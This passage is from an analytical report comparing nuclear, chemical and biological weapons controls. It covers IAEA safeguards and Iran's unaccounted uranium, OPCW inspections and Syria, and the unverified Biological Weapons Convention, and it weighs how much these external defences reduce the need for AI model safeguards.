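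The 31 states without an Additional Protocol must have included Iran, because it had a comprehensive agreement and far too much material for a small quantities protocol. The IAEA could therefore confirm for 2024 that Iran's declared material had stayed in peaceful use, while its questions about undeclared material remained open. A reader who sees only the confirmation may wrongly think the agency has cleared Iran.

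Close monitoring costs little compared with defence budgets. The IAEA (2025) estimated that applying Iran's Additional Protocol and checking its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal would cost €10.4 million a year. Voluntary contributions were to cover €4.6 million of this, almost half.

### Guards, exports and missing material

Nuclear safeguards can reveal that material is missing, but preventing theft depends on physical protection, such as fences, guards, alarms and staff checks. The IAEA has far less authority over physical protection than over safeguards. Responsibility for nuclear security "rests entirely" with each state (IAEA, 2025), and the agency helps those that ask. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material does bind its members. An amendment adopted in 2005, which took effect only in 2016, extended it from international transport to material in domestic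 use and storage. But the convention created no inspectorate to check how well states protect their material, so a state can account for all of its material and still guard it badly.

Export controls apply to the equipment for making fissile material. Exporting governments formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with the help of technology that other countries had supplied for peaceful use. The group's members agree on lists of goods that need an export licence. Some have only nuclear uses, while others, such as certain machine tools, also have industrial uses. Members generally require a buyer's country to have comprehensive safeguards before they export the specifically nuclear goods.

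The group's guidelines are not legally binding, and each government enforces them through its own licensing office. Members have also made exceptions for political reasons, as in 2008, when they exempted India from the requirement for comprehensive safeguards. Loose controls in some countries were a more dangerous weakness. They helped a network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, which bought some of its parts in those countries, supply enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea for years before governments broke it up in the early 2000s. Export controls made this trade slower and more expensive and gave intelligence agencies purchases to look for, but they didn't prevent it.

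States also report lost, stolen and smuggled material to the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database. Most reports concern material that can't be used in a nuclear weapon. However, police in Georgia and Moldova have caught smugglers with small amounts of highly enriched uranium, far less than a significant quantity. The arrests show that police can catch some smugglers, but they also raise concerns about security wherever the uranium came from. These cases can't be used to calculate how often controls succeed, because nobody knows how many smugglers got through and reporting to the database is voluntary.

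### Iran's missing stockpile

Iran should have been a favourable case for nuclear safeguards. Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected its facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The inspectors knew with unusual precision how much enriched uranium the country had.

Inspectors knew less about Iran's past nuclear work. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that three undeclared locations had belonged to an organised nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that Iran had never credibly explained the nuclear material there. On 12 June 2025 the Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had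 withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

At the start of the war, the IAEA estimates, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the rest from information such as past operating records. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235:

440.9 × 0.60 / 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

This agrees with The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, which uses the agency's yardstick to calculate that the material would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has enriched uranium to this level. Iran denies wanting a bomb.

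Inspections partly resumed for a while under an agreement reached in Cairo in September 2025. Castanet's *Unable to verify uranium* describes inspectors' visits to several undamaged sites, including the Tehran research reactor. They were not allowed into the bombed ones. Iran ended the agreement in November, after the IAEA's Board passed another resolution, and new American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 stopped verification again. Since then inspectors have reached only the Bushehr power plant, which was never the main concern, in June and September.

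In a report of 13 November 2026, Grossi, the IAEA's director general, wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material. Besides the 440.9 kg, inspectors cannot account for 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, The Business Times reports. The agency is increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. Inspectors had planned their first visit for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The inspectors still don't know exactly where the plant is, or whether it contains nuclear material.

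The agency can still observe some activity at Iran's nuclear sites. In early 2026 it saw regular vehicle traffic in commercial satellite images of the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The Jerusalem Post reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg of the 60% material remains at one site. In October, Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Satellite images show construction well and can show vehicles outside a tunnel, but somebody has to go inside to find out what the vehicles took away.

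Iran's government blames the war. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, argued that no country could give access to sites under attack, that the IAEA had stopped inspecting first, and that the IAEA had never reported the diversion of even "one gram". He is right that the inspectors left because of the bombing. But danger at the bombed sites doesn't explain why Iran has withheld reports on its material, which it could send from an office. In February 2026 the IAEA also offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at the Iranian nuclear organisation's headquarters in Tehran. The lack of reported diversion is weak evidence because the IAEA can't tell whether material is missing without access to it, and the finding of non-compliance concerned undeclared material anyway.

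Iran's complaint points to a real problem, because a government that thinks inspectors' reports will help its enemies choose targets has a reason to keep inspectors out, whether or not it is building a bomb. The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings against Iran, and the United States is now offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

### Slow consequences

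The IAEA's statute requires its Board to report findings of non-compliance to the UN Security Council, but the Board took 15 months to refer its June 2025 finding against Iran. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, the Board put off the report at successive meetings to give Iran time to cooperate. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to refer the case, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto action in the Security Council.

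The dispute over inspections was still unresolved in late November. Iran had already said that inspections could not resume under American threats of attack. On 29 November the head of its nuclear organisation added that the IAEA must condemn the strikes before asking for access to the sites, according to JNS's *Iran*.

Syria's case took even longer. Speaking for Britain in September 2026, Farrey (2026, *Syria*) told the Board that Syria had taken significant steps to resolve safeguards questions that had been open for fifteen years. It took these steps after the Assad government fell, which suggests that the change of government did more to bring them about than the Board's patience or pressure.

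North Korea shows how a state can leave the safeguards system. It joined the NPT in 1985, and material accounting worked in 1992, when IAEA inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. A decade of crises and bargaining followed, until North Korea expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, announced its withdrawal. It tested a nuclear device in 2006. The treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and nobody has found a way to stop a state from using the treaty's benefits first and then leaving. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009. *Safeguards in 2025*, the agency's leaflet on its priorities for the year, still lists readiness to return if asked.

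Members could close some of these gaps, for example by making the Additional Protocol compulsory or agreeing on penalties for withdrawal. But the treaty's review conference failed in May 2026, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. The failure didn't affect inspections, because the inspectors' legal powers don't depend on these conferences, but it makes members less likely to agree on stronger rules soon.

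### Does it count if the alarm went off?

Defenders of nuclear safeguards can reply that the system worked as designed in Iran. The IAEA knows when it lost access to the uranium, how much there was and at what enrichment, and it has reported this every quarter, so governments know there is a problem. Biology has no equivalent inspectorate, so if a state's pathogen stocks went missing, there might be no international record that they had existed.

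This reply has merit. An alarm gives other governments time to respond, and the prospect of one may deter a state from cheating. But a war shown on live television was easy to detect. A quiet violation by a government that keeps its declared sites open is a fairer test, and the record there is mixed. Inspectors quickly caught North Korea's false declaration but missed Iraq's secret programme. Knowing that 440.9 kg is unaccounted for also does not help anyone find it. The timeliness goal for such material is one month, and by the end of November 2026 the gap had lasted more than 17 months.

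The war also caused a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. Within days it ended on-site inspections, interrupted Iran's reporting and broke the continuity of knowledge that seals and cameras had preserved. Anyone who had treated these safeguards as independent, and multiplied the chances of a violation getting past each one, would have greatly overstated their combined reliability.

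Outside defences against nuclear weapons are strong in the sense that hardly anyone can make fissile material, and a state building a large plant for it runs a high risk of discovery. They are much weaker at forcing a determined government to stop. An AI safeguard would do little about that weakness, because such a government employs its own experts. Castanet reports that the Isfahan site alone has thousands of nuclear scientists. Losing track of Iran's stockpile would affect the value of an AI safeguard much more if some of the uranium passed to people without that expertise. Stopping a small group is a different task from restraining a state, but both depend on the material staying where its owners put it.

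### Radioactive sources

The argument that existing controls are strong is weakest for radiological weapons, which need neither enriched uranium nor plutonium. Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat cancer, and industry uses them to sterilise equipment and inspect welds. These sources are spread over a very large number of sites, many of them open to the public and few nearly as secure as a nuclear plant. Because most sources contain no material that could fuel a nuclear explosion, IAEA inspectors don't account for them as they do for uranium.

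Under the IAEA's Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, governments should license the more dangerous sources, keep a national register of them and check buyers before allowing exports. Many governments have promised to follow the code, but it is not legally binding and no inspectorate enforces it. Sources tend to go missing through neglect as well as theft, for instance when a clinic closes or a company goes bankrupt and nobody pays for disposal.

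Replacing equipment that contains radioactive material is a partial remedy that doesn't involve AI or inspectors. Some hospitals have replaced the caesium machines they used to irradiate blood with X-ray machines, which contain no radioactive source to steal.

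## How well do the chemical weapons treaty and precursor controls work?

Nuclear controls benefit from scarcity, since hardly anyone can make plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Chemical controls can't rely on scarcity, because water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine and manufacturers turn many weapons precursors into pesticides, plastics and medicines. Governments couldn't ban these chemicals without closing much of the chemical industry. They have instead outlawed using them for weapons, and they inspect some of the plants and check some of the sales that could contribute to a weapon.

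### A ban on a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. Israel signed but never ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never signed. Members may not develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks whether they comply.

Under the convention, any toxic chemical is a weapon if someone makes, keeps or uses it to hurt people through its toxicity, even if it is not on the convention's lists. In February 2026, five European governments announced that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, an unlisted frog toxin that can also be made in a laboratory. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias, who then led the organisation, explained that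 it doesn't matter where a chemical comes from or how it is made, so using epibatidine to kill breaks the ban.

The ban therefore also covers newly invented poisons. But inspectors and customs officers can't see what a chemical is intended for, so they work from three lists of chemicals, called schedules. The schedules determine what members must declare and which plants OPCW inspects. A fourth group covers plants that make large amounts of unscheduled organic chemicals.

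| Group | What it covers | OPCW inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapon agents and close precursors with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and ricin | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors with limited commercial uses | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | Plants making unscheduled organic chemicals above set amounts | 130 |

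The rules are tightest for Schedule 1 chemicals. A member may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Members can also add chemicals to the schedules, but the process is slow. They added the Novichok nerve agents after an attack in England in March 2018, and the change took effect in June 2020.

### Routine inspections and their cost

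Each member sends the OPCW a yearly declaration of its relevant plants and what they make. Inspectors then visit some of those plants to check that the declarations are accurate. The American Chemical Society describes these visits as cooperative. Inspectors can confirm that a declared plant is making the declared product, but they learn nothing about buildings the government left off its list. IAEA nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq before 1991.

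The 200 inspections in 2025 took place in 39 countries. ACS reports that members had declared more than 5,000 industrial sites by 2014. If there are still about 5,000, OPCW inspects about 4% of them a year, or each site once every 25 years on average. Inspectors return much sooner to plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals, so an ordinary plant may go even longer between inspections.

The number of industry inspections has also fallen. India's *Agenda Item 13* (2025) urged OPCW to return to 241 a year, its normal number before the COVID-19 pandemic. In OPCW (2025), members approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, and set a 2026 budget of €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification. The verification budget is only about three times what the IAEA expected to spend on fully monitoring Iran.

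In November 2026, OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the members' annual conference that about €20 million in contributions, roughly a quarter of the budget, had not arrived. She had asked every division to pause operational activities from the start of December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reports that planned operations would stop on 1 January if the arrears didn't arrive very soon.

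Most of the shortfall seems to come from the United States. By October it had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution, the weapons expert Greg Koblentz told Reuters in a story The Times of Israel published as *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The missing €13.6 million would account for about two-thirds of the shortfall. The OPCW had already used up an €8 million reserve. One unpaid bill therefore threatens factory inspections, the search for old weapons in Syria and the training of national officials at the same time.

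### The inspection nobody requests

A member of the convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in that country, including at undeclared sites. The accused government can protect unrelated secrets inside the site, but it can't refuse the inspection. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. IAEA inspectors have no comparable right to go anywhere at short notice.

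No member had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, 24 years after the convention took effect, and OPCW's March 2026 account of its work includes none. A government that requests one loses credibility if inspectors find nothing, and its choice of site may reveal where it gets its intelligence. After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed suspected weapons sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, despite the risks of a request. An inspection might have produced evidence that other governments could examine, although Syria could have obstructed it.

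Governments have preferred a milder procedure under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member can ask for clarification of suspicious conduct and, if its doubts remain after 60 days, request a special session of all members. Britain and 44 other members put formal questions to Russia in October 2021 about an earlier poisoning of Navalny. According to The Trench's *OPCW*, 55 members issued a joint statement on the case at the annual conference that followed. Neither the questions nor the statement required Russia to admit inspectors.

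### The stockpiles that inspectors watched disappear

The convention's greatest success is the destruction of its members' declared stockpiles. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, mostly in Russia and the United States. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction, which ended on 7 July 2023 when the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky destroyed a sarin-filled rocket, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) confirms that all declared stockpiles were gone that month, 11 years after the treaty's last deadline.

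Nuclear disarmament has not matched this destruction of chemical weapons, since the five recognised nuclear-weapon states still have their arsenals. Destroying the weapons also prevents anyone from stealing or selling them. Some dangerous remnants are still in the ground. By the end of January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared chemical weapons that its forces abandoned in China, about 86%. The larger uncertainty is about weapons that governments never declared.

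### What Syria hid

Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. The attack killed more than 1,400 civilians, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped remove and destroy them. Syrian forces then kept using both sarin and chlorine, according to The Trench's *Remarks at the CWCC webinar on ‘Reinforcing the Norm Against Chemical Weapons’*.

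The OPCW responded slowly to chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators first formally blamed the Syrian government in April 2020, for attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes this as the organisation's first such finding against any member. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. In January 2026, a year after the government responsible had lost power, investigators concluded that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

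In Syria, the treaty's detection worked better than its enforcement. From 2014, OPCW staff reported 26 gaps and contradictions in the country's declarations, some involving large quantities of agents and munitions. By March 2026, they had resolved only seven. Inspectors knew the declarations were unreliable, but they couldn't establish what was missing while Bashar al-Assad's government controlled the sites.

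Assad's fall in December 2024 gave inspectors much better access. More than 100 places may have been part of Syria's chemical weapons programme, and the OPCW had visited 20 of them by March 2026. In May its team found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, Asharq Al-Awsat reports.

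Even a cooperative government can lose track of old weapons. In January 2026 inspectors travelled to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, which they had asked the Syrian authorities to leave in place. When the inspectors arrived, officials said the cylinders were gone, and the next day they reported that a local scrapyard had destroyed them a month earlier. Syria promised to investigate. OPCW members have since restored Syria's rights in the organisation, a decision Britain welcomed in the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

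Another limit is that no schedule includes chlorine, because the world uses too much of it for inspectors to follow. Using it as a weapon is plainly illegal, yet a government can buy it in bulk without declaring anything to the OPCW. More thorough routine inspections would have made little difference to the Syrian chlorine attacks.

### Poisonings and tear gas

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that summer after handling a discarded container of the poison. Britain blames Russian agents. In 2020 Navalny survived his first poisoning, with a nerve agent from the same family. Russia denies responsibility for these attacks.

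If Britain is right, Russia passed verification while keeping a nerve agent it had not declared. That would make the verified destruction of a stockpile weak evidence that a country has no small secret laboratory. It would not show that Russia could have hidden an arsenal, because an assassination takes only a tiny quantity.

The disputed chemical in Ukraine is CS, a much milder agent used as tear gas. OPCW teams analysed battlefield samples on three visits and repeatedly confirmed that they contained it. The convention lets police use CS against rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using it this way. In November 2026 Ukraine published an investigation that blamed Russian forces, and OPCW staff confirmed that the investigation's methods were sound, according to the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement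 to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

Britain wants the OPCW to identify for itself who carried out chemical attacks, but members have given it standing authority to do that only in Syria. Elsewhere, its staff can identify a chemical, but members would have to decide case by case whether it may name the user. In March, Arias said of reported chemical attacks in Sudan that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative".

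### Licences, suppliers and suspicious orders

Licensing offices and companies run precursor controls, which are a separate layer of defence from international inspections. The convention supports these controls by barring members from sending Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members. Members exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members must obtain a certificate stating how the buyer will use the chemicals.

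The Australia Group extends these controls. Governments formed it in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with materials from foreign companies against Iran. Its 43 participants, including the European Union, agree on common lists of precursors and production equipment, and each writes them into its own export law. The lists include chemicals outside the convention's schedules, as well as biological materials, which present different problems.

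A company that wants to export a listed item must apply to its government for a licence. Officials consider the buyer, the stated use and any intelligence, and may refuse. If they do, they tell the other participants, who are expected to consult them before approving a similar sale, so that the buyer can't just try another country. Many governments also require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows or suspects that they are meant for a weapon.

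The arrangement isn't legally binding, and neither China nor Russia takes part, though both have their own export controls. Licensing also works only if exporters apply for licences. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three companies of sending chemicals to Syria between 2014 and 2016 without the licences that EU rules required. The case shows that prosecutors can enforce the rules, but illegal exports can continue for a long time before anyone stops them.

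Export licences don't cover purchases within a country, where the seller may be the only person able to spot a problem. A careful supplier checks who the customer is and whether the order fits the customer's business. Companies in the European Union must report suspicious transactions involving explosives precursors within 24 hours. Britain has similar rules, which also cover some poisons. These laws were written mainly to prevent home-made bombs, so they protect against toxic weapons only when the chemicals or poisons needed to make them are listed.

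The United States had an unusually direct control on theft from chemical plants, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). Companies holding more than set amounts of about 300 chemicals had to report them to the government, which then identified the sites most at risk. More than 3,000 such sites had to follow a security plan and accept inspections. In July 2023 Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse. Inspections stopped, and companies could no longer use the programme to check staff against the government's terrorist watchlist. Plants may have kept their fences and guards, but federal inspectors could no longer require them to. Two years later Congress had still not renewed the programme.

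As with most layers of defence, nobody knows what share of attempts get past these controls. A low number of suspicious-order reports could mean that few people are trying to buy precursors for weapons, or that sellers aren't noticing those who do.

### How AI could affect chemical controls

OPCW has begun to examine whether AI will weaken its methods. A group of 15 experts spent 2025 studying the question and published its findings in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026). The group found that AI tools for planning chemical synthesis and predicting toxicity help legitimate research, but could also reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify a toxic chemical. It didn't estimate the size of that reduction.

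The experts were also concerned about automated laboratories, which sometimes run experiments for customers in other countries. Most are still research facilities, but companies have begun to sell the equipment. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have traditionally looked for specialised staff and facilities, and a small team that orders the work remotely may have fewer of either for them to find.

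Some of the report's 16 recommendations concern outside checks on AI tools. The OPCW would keep a list of companies that offer synthesis-planning software, paying special attention to products that anyone can use without verification, and would warn the companies about the risks. It would also identify signs of misuse, such as unusual query patterns, for national authorities to watch for. These would be requests and guidance, since the OPCW has no power to regulate software companies. Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026), in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, present the assessment as purely scientific and leave the political decisions to the director-general and member states.

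AI might strengthen inspections too. Members submit declarations in several languages, and the experts want software to translate them, make the data searchable and flag inconsistencies for a person to check. They also suggest using AI to anticipate dangerous chemicals and precursors that the current lists miss. The results could help governments update their controls, but would need close protection. The OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails in the five months before March 2026, and some of the attacks on its systems were highly targeted.

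Members have not yet turned this advice into new rules. At the November 2026 conference, Britain warned that AI "may also alter proliferation risks" and asked for substantial reform of verification at the convention's next review. That review is in 2028, and AI developers will release many models before then.

### Between the nuclear and biological regimes

Chemical controls fall between nuclear and biological ones on most of the four tests from the start of the comparison. Their legal coverage is broad, and the nuclear-weapon states accept the same chemical inspections as everyone else. But inspectors track a much smaller share of the relevant material than the IAEA does in a country with full nuclear safeguards. Chemical inspectors listed 26 problems with Syria's declarations, while no inspectorate exists to do similar work on biological weapons.

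The share of would-be attackers who get past chemical controls is unknown but probably higher than for nuclear controls, because someone who fails to buy one chemical may find another, while fissile material has no easy substitute. This also makes chemical controls less independent of AI, since a model that suggested alternatives to a controlled chemical could help someone avoid the licensing check as well as solve the chemistry.

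The regime is weakest at responding to violations. Syria kept its seat for years while its forces used chemical weapons, no member has faced a challenge inspection, and in most countries OPCW can't say who carried out a chemical attack without a new decision by its members. OPCW's members can refer a case to the Security Council, as the IAEA's Board did with Iran, but Russia can veto action there.

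For the argument about AI safeguards, the gaps in coverage matter more than the weak enforcement. The governments that escaped punishment had their own experts, so a model's refusal would have hardly hindered them. Someone without that expertise might gain more from a model and need only chemicals that inspectors and export offices don't monitor. The first premise, that outside defences against nuclear and chemical weapons are strong, is therefore much harder to defend for chemical weapons. A developer that relaxed its chemical safeguards because of the treaty would be relying on inspectors who mostly visit declared factories.

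## What does the Biological Weapons Convention check, and what does it leave unchecked?

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) promise not to make biological weapons, but the treaty has no inspectors, so they mostly have to trust each other. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls the treaty essentially "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". In 2025 international inspectors made 200 visits to chemical plants to check for weapons work, but there were no visits to vaccine factories or disease laboratories under the BWC.

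### A ban without an organisation

The convention took effect in 1975 and was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. Members may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, or help anyone else get them. They must destroy any they have and take the measures needed to stop such work on their own territory. By September 2025 the treaty had 189 members, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Israel has never signed it, while Egypt and Syria signed but did not ratify it.

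Like the chemical treaty, the BWC bans things according to their purpose, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of the analyst Richard Guthrie's reports from the treaty's meetings, explains that everything relevant to the convention is forbidden unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. For example, growing dangerous bacteria is allowed for testing a vaccine but not for an attack. Unlike the chemical treaty, the BWC has no lists of substances that members must declare, so it gives inspectors no obvious place to start.

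The convention also has no legally binding declarations, no routine inspections and no equivalent of the chemical treaty's challenge inspection. Members created a Geneva-based Implementation Support Unit in 2006 and enlarged it from three staff to four in 2022. The unit organises meetings, helps governments that want to join and collects reports.

### Reports that many members don't file

Since 1987, members have exchanged yearly reports called confidence-building measures. Each report covers a country's research centres and laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws, vaccine factories and any past weapons programme. Reports are due by 15 April, but a government that misses the deadline faces no penalty.

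Members call the confidence-building reports "politically binding" but disagree about whether that means they have to file them. *BWC confidence building measures* notes that no more than half of members filed one in any year before 2021. Participation has since improved. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024, about 60% of the membership. By 12 September 2025, members had filed 108 for that year.

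Even a complete set of reports would reveal little about cheating. The BWC has no formal capacity to compile or summarise them, so each government must read the others' reports itself. It is also widely agreed that the reports lack the detail needed to judge compliance. If a government leaves a laboratory out, no inspector will look for it. Reporting does have some value at home, because a ministry must find out which laboratories its country has to fill in the forms.

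### Where a suspicious government can complain

A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V of the convention. Members have held a formal consultative meeting only twice. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest, and in 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Members did not agree on a finding at either meeting.

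Article VI lets a member take its complaint to the UN Security Council, which can order an investigation. In late 2022, Russia became the first member to try this. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members of the Council abstained. Few governments found the Russian allegations credible, but even a well-founded complaint against Russia or any of the other four permanent members would probably fail, because the accused country could veto the investigation.

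The UN Secretary-General can also investigate suspected chemical or biological attacks, under a mechanism that dates from 1987 and is separate from the convention. Any UN member can report a suspected attack, and the Secretary-General can then send a team from a list of experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. A team confirmed the use of sarin at Ghouta in Syria in 2013. No one has yet used the mechanism to investigate an alleged biological attack. It has no standing inspectorate, and its experts need the host government's consent to enter the country. It covers only the use of weapons, so the Secretary-General can't use it to examine a suspected programme before an attack.

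### Why inspectors can't count pathogens

The accounting that can reveal missing plutonium would not work for pathogens, because they multiply. Someone could take a tiny sample from a laboratory, leave the stock looking unchanged and grow more elsewhere, so there can be no useful equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity. Laboratories also routinely destroy samples, so a missing one needn't be suspicious.

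The equipment causes a similar problem. Fluegel points out that the same machines and processes can produce a medicine or a weapon, so an observer can't immediately tell legitimate research from a covert programme. Such work also needs far less space than uranium enrichment, which makes satellite images less useful. Even an attack may look like a natural outbreak at first.

Some specialists have concluded that true verification of the BWC may be impossible. They are right if verification means accounting for all the material, as it does for plutonium. But inspectors can also check whether a site's output, purchases, staff and security fit the work it claims to do. A vaccine factory, for example, should be producing vaccine. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors became suspicious of Iraq partly because it had imported far more of an ordinary laboratory supply than its hospitals could have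 used. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. The case shows that detection is possible, but those inspectors had much wider powers than any government would accept in peacetime, so a normal inspectorate might not manage it.

### What the Soviet Union hid

The Soviet Union helped write the BWC and was one of the three governments that kept its official text. Soon after signing in 1972, it expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

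Foreign governments had at least one strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons program. *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024) describes an anthrax outbreak that killed 70 residents of Sverdlovsk in 1979 after an accident at a weapons plant. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but nobody had the right to inspect the site, and scientists argued about the explanation for years. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had been filing confidence-building reports since the first exchange in 1987.

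Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, told Western governments how large the programme was. British and American specialists visited several of the sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied doing any weapons work, but the visitors saw enough to conclude that the programme was offensive.

The Soviet case is strong evidence against relying on a ban that nobody checks, since one of the treaty's main sponsors broke it on a huge scale for almost two decades. It is weaker evidence that inspections would have stopped the programme. The 1991 visitors succeeded partly because a defector had described what to look for. The Soviet government of the 1970s would have been very unlikely to let inspectors into its military laboratories, though other governments would have learned something from a refusal.

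Similar suspicions persist today. Patrick and Barton report that the US government believes Russia and North Korea have secret offensive programmes. According to The Washington Times (2025), the US State Department said in 2025 that nobody had verified the dismantling of a Chinese programme. The department dates that programme from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s, but China denies ever having had one. Without a neutral inspectorate, a falsely accused government has no good way to clear its name, and other governments must decide whether to trust American intelligence, just as they had to judge Russia's claims about Ukraine.

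### The inspection system that failed in 2001

Negotiators came close to creating an inspectorate. From 1995 the Ad Hoc Group worked on a legally binding protocol to the BWC, and by spring 2001 its chair had produced a full draft of about 200 pages. The draft would have required members to declare certain sites, such as biological defence laboratories and vaccine factories. A new organisation would have visited some declared sites at random and asked for clarification where a declaration looked wrong. Members could also have requested an investigation of a suspected violation.

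In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that further changes to the text wouldn't make it acceptable. It had three main objections. The protocol would not catch cheats, who could work at undeclared sites or hide behind legitimate research. Visits could expose American defence work and companies' trade secrets. And the protocol might weaken export controls, including those of the Australia Group, because some countries wanted fewer restrictions on their access to biotechnology.

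Defenders of the draft replied that it would have made cheating harder and more expensive, because a government would have had to either lie about a site that inspectors might visit or build a secret one. They said it was never supposed to prove that every member was complying. They added that the host could limit what visitors saw, and that chemical companies already operated under OPCW inspections. On exports, they argued that the convention itself forbids members to help others obtain biological weapons, so governments would keep the right and the duty to refuse dangerous sales.

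The American objection about detection would be decisive only if an inspectorate with a high pass rate were useless, and against a long programme it might not be. Suppose inspectors had just a one-in-ten chance each year of exposing a secret programme. Over 15 years, their chance of exposing it at least once would be

1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.79

or 79%. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each year's chance is independent of the last. A government that had learned to fool inspectors might fool them every time, which would make the true figure much lower. There is also a danger that governments would take a clean report too seriously. The calculation does suggest why a weak inspectorate might worry a state with a large, lasting programme, even though it would have little chance of catching a project that took a few months.

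The objection about secrets is harder to settle, because what visitors might learn is more valuable at some sites than at others. But the chemical industry's experience suggests that companies can accept inspections and still protect their trade secrets.

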